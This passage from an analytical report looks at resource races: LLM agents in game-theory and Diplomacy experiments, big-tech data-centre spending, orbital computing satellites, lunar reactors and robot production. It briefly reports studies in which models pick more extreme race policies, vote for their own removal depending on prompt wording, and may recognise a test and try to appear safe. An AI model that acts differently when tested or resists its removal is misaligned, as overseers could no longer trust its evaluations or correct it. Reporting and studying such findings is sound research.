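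Experiments with people may not predict such races well. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) compared people with leading models in an idealised race to develop AI and found that the models followed more extreme policies than people did. If several blocs relied on the same model, they could all make the same extreme choice at once.

### How much the wording decides

A model's goals in these games come from its instructions, and small changes in wording can reverse its behaviour. In one of Rehm's tests, one sentence of framing raised the share of agents voting for their own removal from 2.5 to 91 per cent. Such an agent has no settled attitude to self-sacrifice that an experiment could measure. An AI system with stable aims of its own might behave quite differently from one that has just received a role.

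*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) found that agents tended to cooperate when their prompts described a multi-round game in which both sides could gain. One of the games involved allocating network resources. The paper cautions that the results depend on the prompt, context and model. They are therefore compatible with the almost total defection in Tewolde's single-round games, but the contrast makes general statements about "cooperative" or "aggressive" AI unreliable.

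Models may also recognise the game they are playing. In Tewolde's experiments they did best in the prisoner's dilemma, possibly because their training data contain many discussions of it. A model that recognises a test might give the textbook answer or try to appear safe, and in a simulated nuclear war it might take risks because no real people can die. Many of the tested models are also small, inexpensive versions, and all are far less capable than systems that could run an industry without human help.

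### Games in which early gains raise later capacity

In GovSim and the energy game, taking more in one round doesn't help an agent take more in the next, so neither game resembles a compounding race. The board game Diplomacy comes closer. Seven powers compete for 34 supply centres, 12 of which are unowned at the start. Each centre supports one army or fleet, so early captures provide the forces for later ones. *DipLLM* (2025) trained a model to play a version without negotiation, in which a power wins by controlling a majority of the centres.

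*Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) tested how well different models play France in the board game Diplomacy, with 20 matches per model. When players could not negotiate, OpenAI's o3 scored 3.1 points more than Kimi-K2, a Chinese model. With three rounds of negotiation per turn, its lead shrank to 0.65 points, too little to distinguish from chance. A player's relations with others tended to worsen as its military grew. Both findings are consistent with weaker players using diplomacy to restrain the strongest, though 20 matches are too few to establish this. Growth in the game is also limited, because a power that starts with three supply centres wins with 18, which takes fewer than three doublings.

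In a simulated market described in the survey *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (2025), competing agents copied one another and also tried to stand out. Imitation did not keep them level, and a winner-takes-all pattern emerged. *CivBench* (2026) uses the computer game Civilization VI, in which cities produce settlers who found more cities. It measures how well agents gather information and carry out their plans, not whether rivals can maintain a balance.

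In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), agents gather energy over 1,000 steps and can share it, reproduce or attack one another. Early gains could compound through offspring, but the simulation limits reproduction. After reaching that limit with plenty of energy, GPT-4.1-mini agents stayed where they were, while GPT-4o agents kept exploring. A slower party could catch up only with rivals that stopped, as the GPT-4.1-mini agents did.

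## What companies and states are doing now about energy, land and orbit

Companies that build data centres and rockets risk hundreds of billions of dollars, so their conduct is better evidence of what competition for resources makes people do than that of language models, which lose nothing when a simulated fishery collapses. These companies are competing for electricity, building sites and room in low orbit, but not yet for the planets or the Sun's whole output. They still depend on human workers and outside suppliers.

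### Spending on data centres

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion on buildings and equipment, mostly for AI, in the third quarter of 2026, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts their combined planned spending for the year at $720 billion to $740 billion. By its figures, their yearly spending has nearly tripled since 2024, doubling about every 16 months.

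| | Plan for 2026, as of January | Plan for 2026, as of October | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion | 10% |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion | 11% |
| Microsoft | about $140 billion | $170 billion | 21% |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion | 12% |

All four companies raised their spending plans, and none moved far ahead of the others. Amazon, the largest spender, saw its share of the total fall from about 31 per cent to 30 per cent.

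New competitors can still join if they have enough money. SpaceX, the rocket company that now also owns the AI developer xAI, plans to invest $88.1 billion in 2026 and $278 billion in 2027, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Finance.ua's *Техногіганти втратили $900 млрд капіталізації через ШІ*. Its planned 2027 spending is more than any of the four companies plans to spend in 2026.

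A doubling time of 16 months is within Binder's range for a fully automated economy, but the data centres are growing on money from advertising, online shopping and older software, and increasingly from lenders, rather than by reinvesting their own output. Finance.ua reports that Google, Meta and Amazon together had $36.4 billion left after investment in the third quarter of 2025, and were $45.2 billion short a year later. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) adds that five large technology companies sold $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026. Bank of America expects spending of up to $1,163 billion in 2027.

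This kind of growth stops when investors lose patience. The largest technology companies lost almost $900 billion in market value after their autumn results. A self-replicating industry would not have this limit, because it could expand without raising money.

### Electricity and permission to build

Forethought's study of data centres in space reports that a new data centre may wait up to five years for a grid connection in many parts of the United States. Some companies therefore generate their own power. xAI installed hundreds of megawatts of gas generation in Memphis and had its first data centre there running in 122 days. Its successor, Colossus 2, was the largest operating AI data centre in Epoch AI's September 2026 ranking. Its capacity was about 946 megawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

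An early place in the queue for a grid connection is valuable because everyone behind it has to wait. The same is true of gas turbines, whose makers have orders for several years ahead. But companies without a grid connection can generate their own power without adding much to their total costs. Forethought estimates that building and running one gigawatt of computing for five years costs $37.6 billion with a grid connection, $42.5 billion with solar panels and batteries, and $36.8 billion with solar panels and gas. Solar panels and batteries cost only 13 per cent more than a grid connection overall because chips and other computing equipment account for $25.6 billion in every case.

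Local opposition may protect early builders more, because a company that has already built in a place that restricts data centres keeps its site while its rivals must look elsewhere. Residents had blocked or delayed American projects worth over $98 billion by mid-2025, according to an industry estimate that Forethought cites. CBS News' *SpaceX gets FCC approval for 1 million satellites to build data centers* reports that voters approved dozens of proposals to restrict data centres in the November 2026 midterms. These votes also make unregulated places more attractive, and companies that want to build in orbit cite the backlash as a reason.

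China can add power much faster than the United States. By official counts, China added about 430 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, and the United States added about 49 gigawatts, including batteries. Nearly two thirds of the Chinese additions were solar panels, which produce nothing at night, so the real difference is smaller. The difference is still large compared with what AI needs. At Forethought's prices, the $730 billion that the four American companies plan to spend in 2026 would pay for only about 19 gigawatts of computing.

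America leads in chips. Its export rules bar the sale of the most advanced ones to Chinese companies, though LaC News24 notes that the rules do not stop those companies from using such chips remotely. Each country leads in something the other needs, so neither can gain a runaway lead while it lacks the other input, but both are working to remove that limit.

### Satellites planned and satellites launched

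On 25 November 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses the radio links of American satellites, approved SpaceX's plan for Starmind, a network of up to a million satellites that would work as data centres. Each satellite would measure 70 to 75 metres, according to Szondy (2026), in *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*. In its application, SpaceX described the project as a "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization", meaning one that uses the entire energy output of its star.

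*To ODC or not to ODC* (Christensen and Shi, 2026) lists eight rivals with similar plans: four American, two Chinese, one Indian and one Japanese. The Chinese company ADA Space had already launched 12 computing satellites and used them to run a large language model. It added eight more in October 2026 (Global Times, *China launches eight new satellites to advance space-based AI computing network*, 2026).

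Networks that provide internet access are much further along. SpaceX has just over 11,000 Starlink satellites in orbit and once sought permission for 42,000, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump's FCC Clears Elon Musk's Million-Satellite Plan Despite Concerns Over Collisions* (2026). China plans 12,992 satellites for its state-run network, Guowang. Mediasat's *China launches 29th SatNet group for a planned network of nearly* (2026) reports that Guowang's 29th group went up in November 2026. One recent group contained nine satellites, and if every group did, Guowang would have about 260 in orbit.

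| Network | Purpose | Satellites planned | Satellites launched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starmind (SpaceX) | Computing | 1,000,000 | None under the new licence |
| Starcloud | Computing | 88,000 | 1 test satellite by May 2026 |
| Project Sunrise (Blue Origin) | Computing | 51,600 | None by May 2026 |
| Star Compute (ADA Space) | Computing | 2,800 | 20 |
| Project Suncatcher (Google and Planet) | Computing | 81 in a reference design | Prototypes due in 2027 |
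| Starlink (SpaceX) | Internet | 42,000 | Just over 11,000 |
| Guowang (China) | Internet | 12,992 | Perhaps 260 |

The American companies in the table plan about 400 times as many computing satellites as ADA Space, but ADA Space has launched more. Twenty small satellites give it only a slight lead, since together they have far less computing power than one ordinary data centre.

*FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers* (Smith, 2026) reports that SpaceX must put one Starmind satellite into service by November 2033, 10 per cent of the planned million by 2035, half by 2038 and the rest by 2040. Missing a deadline would end the authorisation. If SpaceX only just met the 2038 deadline, it would then have to launch 250,000 satellites a year, a hundred times the number of Starlinks it launched in 2025. ABI Research's *Number of Active Data Centers in Space* (2026) forecasts at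 most 18,600 computing satellites from all operators by 2035, less than a fifth of the 100,000 SpaceX would need by then.

SpaceX has described the project differently to regulators and investors. Christensen and Shi observe that the American applicants ask the FCC to act quickly in the interest of national competitiveness. But in documents prepared for a public share sale, SpaceX warned investors of "significant technical complexity and unproven technologies" and gave 2028 as the earliest date for deployment. The warning is probably the better guide, because a company can be sued for hiding risks from investors but benefits from sounding confident when it applies for a licence.

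Even the full plan would use only a tiny fraction of the Sun's output. ABI Research's forecast of 1.54 gigawatts from 18,600 satellites implies about 83 kilowatts each. At that rate, a million satellites would provide 83 gigawatts, which would have to double 52 times to match what the Sun emits.

### What independent analysts think of the cost

A data centre in orbit gets almost constant sunlight and needs no land, but launching it costs about $1,500 per kilogram today, by Forethought's estimate. Forethought also compares three lower prices that SpaceX's new rocket, Starship, might reach.

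| Launch price per kilogram | One gigawatt in orbit for five years | Cheapest to dearest option on the ground |
|---|---|---|
| $250 | $48.2 billion | $36.8–42.5 billion |
| $100 | $35.0 billion | $36.8–42.5 billion |
| $50 | $30.3 billion | $36.8–42.5 billion |

Orbit becomes competitive when launch costs fall to around $100 per kilogram, which Forethought thinks SpaceX could reach by using each Starship about ten times. The two lower rows also assume lighter computing equipment. Nobody can yet repair these satellites, so Forethought allows for losing 9 per cent of the chips each year, or 38 per cent over five years.

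Others are less optimistic. The consulting firm BCG thinks computing in orbit now costs 2.5 to 3 times as much as on the ground and is unlikely to become competitive. *Orbital Data Centers* (2026), an academic analysis, finds the idea technically feasible but not generally competitive under its main assumptions. The space engineer Andrew McCalip's calculator, described in *Why the economics of orbital AI are so brutal*, puts the cost of a gigawatt in orbit at $42.4 billion, almost three times the cost on Earth. The implied cost on Earth, roughly $15 billion, is less than Forethought assumes for computing equipment alone, so the two comparisons must include different costs. Leaving out the equipment makes orbit look relatively more expensive, and without it Forethought's $250 case also costs nearly twice as much as a data centre on the grid.

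Assessments of cooling also differ. With no air to carry heat away, satellites have to radiate it from large panels. In *Data Centers in Space* (2026), the Government Accountability Office, which advises the US Congress, describes cooling on this scale as unproven. Forethought calculates that suitable radiators would make up only 2 to 5 per cent of the total cost. The two views are compatible, since such radiators are physically possible but nobody has flown them at the necessary size. ADA Space's latest satellites are testing a 10-kilowatt cooling system, which has about an eighth of the capacity that the average satellite in ABI Research's analysis would need.

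Forethought concludes that orbit will probably not hold a meaningful share of AI computing before 2030, but that companies could put much of their new computing capacity there in the following decade. The forecast assumes that transformative AI, which self-replicating industry would require, is not developed.

### Whether the first into orbit could shut others out

In rocketry, early success makes the next step cheaper. Forethought estimates that a Starship used once would lift cargo for $475 per kilogram. The price would fall to $228 with a reusable booster, and to $93 if the whole rocket flew ten times. Cheaper launches attract more cargo, which pays for more rockets and builds experience. Fuel and ground operations alone cost about $13 per kilogram, which limits how far the price can fall.

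SpaceX's competitors appear to be three to five years behind, and China does not expect to fly its largest planned rocket before 2030. Forethought argues that SpaceX has reason to build data centres in orbit even at a loss. In its view, SpaceX could secure the market and the best orbits before anyone else had a cheap rocket, creating a "structural moat". If industry in space doubled every year, a lead of about that length could turn an even split into a 90 to 10 split. But SpaceX's lead does not compound in the same way, because its satellites cannot build more satellites.

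SpaceX would also have to keep launching satellites to maintain its lead. Starlink satellites last about five years, and if Starmind's did too, SpaceX would have to launch 200,000 a year just to keep a million in orbit. A company that stopped launching would lose its position within a few years, whereas land doesn't need to be replaced.

The licence does not give SpaceX exclusive use of its orbits. It covers backup radio links, and tradingcenter.it's *SpaceX, via libera FCC a 1 milione di satelliti per data center* (2026) notes that SpaceX cannot claim protection from interference by other authorised operators. SpaceX also needs further approval to place satellites above 600 kilometres. Christensen and Shi worry about physical room. Existing procedures were written for radio frequencies, but most of these satellites will communicate by laser, so no authority clearly decides how many may share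 an orbit. A very large network might make the best orbits too crowded for latecomers, even if no one had granted it a right to them.

For now, SpaceX still faces new competitors. In November 2026 a Chinese commercial rocket carried 18 internet satellites into orbit on only its second flight, according to Xinhua's *Chinese Lijian-2 rocket launches new group of satellites* (2026). The rocket can lift 12 tonnes to low orbit, so it would need a dozen flights to match one reusable Starship. *Orbital data centres can complement terrestrial data centres* (Rousseau and Sherrington, 2026) mentions that Jeff Bezos and Eric Schmidt plan to launch data centres with their own rocket companies, and that OpenAI's Sam Altman has reportedly discussed a similar arrangement with the rocket maker Stoke Space. If these plans succeed, Bezos, Schmidt and Altman will not have to depend on SpaceX. Google is protected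 in a different way, because it owns a significant stake in SpaceX and would profit from its rival's success.

Amazon's satellite business and the satellite operator Viasat asked the FCC to reject SpaceX's plan. The objections filed with the FCC were partly about collisions and failures to dispose of satellites, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites* (2026). Both companies compete with SpaceX, so they also had commercial reasons to object. In *Orbital data centers’ feasibility gap is a governance risk* (2026), Lauren Tokos of the Brookings Institution urges the American government to take anticompetitive behaviour by the major satellite companies seriously.

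Officials talk more about leading than about being shut out. FCC chair Brendan Carr said the new networks would "extend America's lead in Super Intelligence". NSDPI's *Evaluating Space Based Data Center Architectures* (2026), a University of Virginia paper, argues that the United States should consider whether orbital computing would preserve its military advantage, as well as its cost. The Pentagon is not yet buying, and an expert quoted in Breaking Defense's *Despite ‘peak hype,’ orbital data centers for AI not yet ready* (2026) summed up the defence market's attitude as "If they build it, we might come."

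Putting AI computers in orbit would also change the balance of power. Forethought expects AI models to be harder to steal there, because nobody can walk in, but considers the satellites unusually easy to observe and destroy. A bloc that moved its AI into orbit would therefore expose it to rivals. If the bloc kept no copies on the ground, this exposure might help enforce an agreement, since rivals could destroy the satellites if the bloc broke it.

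### The Moon and the asteroids

Nobody has built any industry beyond Earth orbit. Japanese and American spacecraft have brought back about 127 grams of asteroid material, nearly all of it from Bennu in 2023. In March 2025 a private lander carried a NASA drill to look for ice near the Moon's south pole, but the lander came down on its side and could not drill. The American company Interlune has agreed to sell helium-3, a rare gas used to cool quantum computers, from lunar soil, but it has not yet mined any.

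States have announced more ambitious projects. The United States wants a 100-kilowatt nuclear reactor ready to launch to the Moon by 2030, and China and Russia plan to build one there together in the mid-2030s. A reactor would give its owner power through the lunar night and make the next machine cheaper to run, so whoever establishes an early position on the Moon could well strengthen it. No one has established such a position yet, and rivals can still enter.

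The American reactor is also the clearest case of a government hurrying because it fears exclusion. In the summer of 2025 Sean Duffy, then acting head of NASA, warned in a directive that the first country to put a reactor on the Moon could declare a "keep-out zone" around it and hinder American plans. The Outer Space Treaty forbids claims to territory, so the fear is that a country could exclude others without legally owning the land. The warning also gives China reason to suspect that the United States intends to declare such a zone itself.

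### Talks about pace, but not about shares

In September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a dialogue with China on advanced AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents. The channel might prevent a misunderstanding from becoming a crisis, but it does not divide energy or orbits between the two countries or limit how fast either may build.

That same month Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Altman agreed that the frontier needed pacing. Both were talking about AI capabilities. Slowing their progress would postpone self-replicating industry, and so give rivals more time to negotiate over resources, but it would not settle who gets them.

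The calls have had no visible effect on construction. Between July and October 2026, the four largest spenders lowered the upper end of their combined spending plans by just $5 billion. Microsoft made the only cut, because suppliers had delivered capacity late, and Meta raised the lower end of its range.

In orbit, the rules require companies to expand at a minimum speed. SpaceX loses its authorisation if it expands its satellite network too slowly, because the FCC does not want one company to hold frequencies that another could use. Christensen and Shi had instead proposed something closer to a cap on expansion, in which regulators would approve part of each network and allow more only after safety rules were ready. The FCC did hold back approval for satellites above 600 kilometres, but it acted only for the United States, and a limit on American companies would not bind Chinese ones.

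### Robots and the missing parts of self-replication

Factories installed about 542,000 industrial robots in 2024, more than half of them in China, according to the International Federation of Robotics. That was about two and a half times as many as ten years earlier, which implies a doubling time of nearly eight years. This is longer than the average doubling time of three years that Epoch AI found for robot production.

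The Japanese manufacturer Fanuc has used its own robots to help make robots for decades, but it still buys chips, metal and many other parts, and people design and maintain the production line. Satellite makers are also automating production. Mediasat reports that an automated line in Tianjin now assembles Guowang satellites in series instead of one at a time. Faster assembly is an advantage, but neither factory produces its own supplies, and nobody has shown a group of machines that can mine, refine, manufacture and repair everything it needs.

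Self-replicating industry would probably strengthen the incentives visible today. Companies are borrowing heavily while their competitors do the same, and they apply for far more room in orbit than they can soon use, because applications are cheap and waiting might put them at a disadvantage. If industry doubled every few months, a delay would be a much greater disadvantage, and companies would be more tempted to claim too much.

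But present growth is a poor guide to how such an industry would divide the resources. Companies keep pace with one another partly because they buy from the same suppliers. Nvidia sells chips to most of them, turbine makers take orders from anyone who can pay, and SpaceX has launched satellites for its competitor Amazon. These suppliers earn more by selling to every side, so they help those who are behind catch up. An actor whose machines could make chips, power stations and rockets would not need these suppliers, and would have no commercial reason to supply its rivals.
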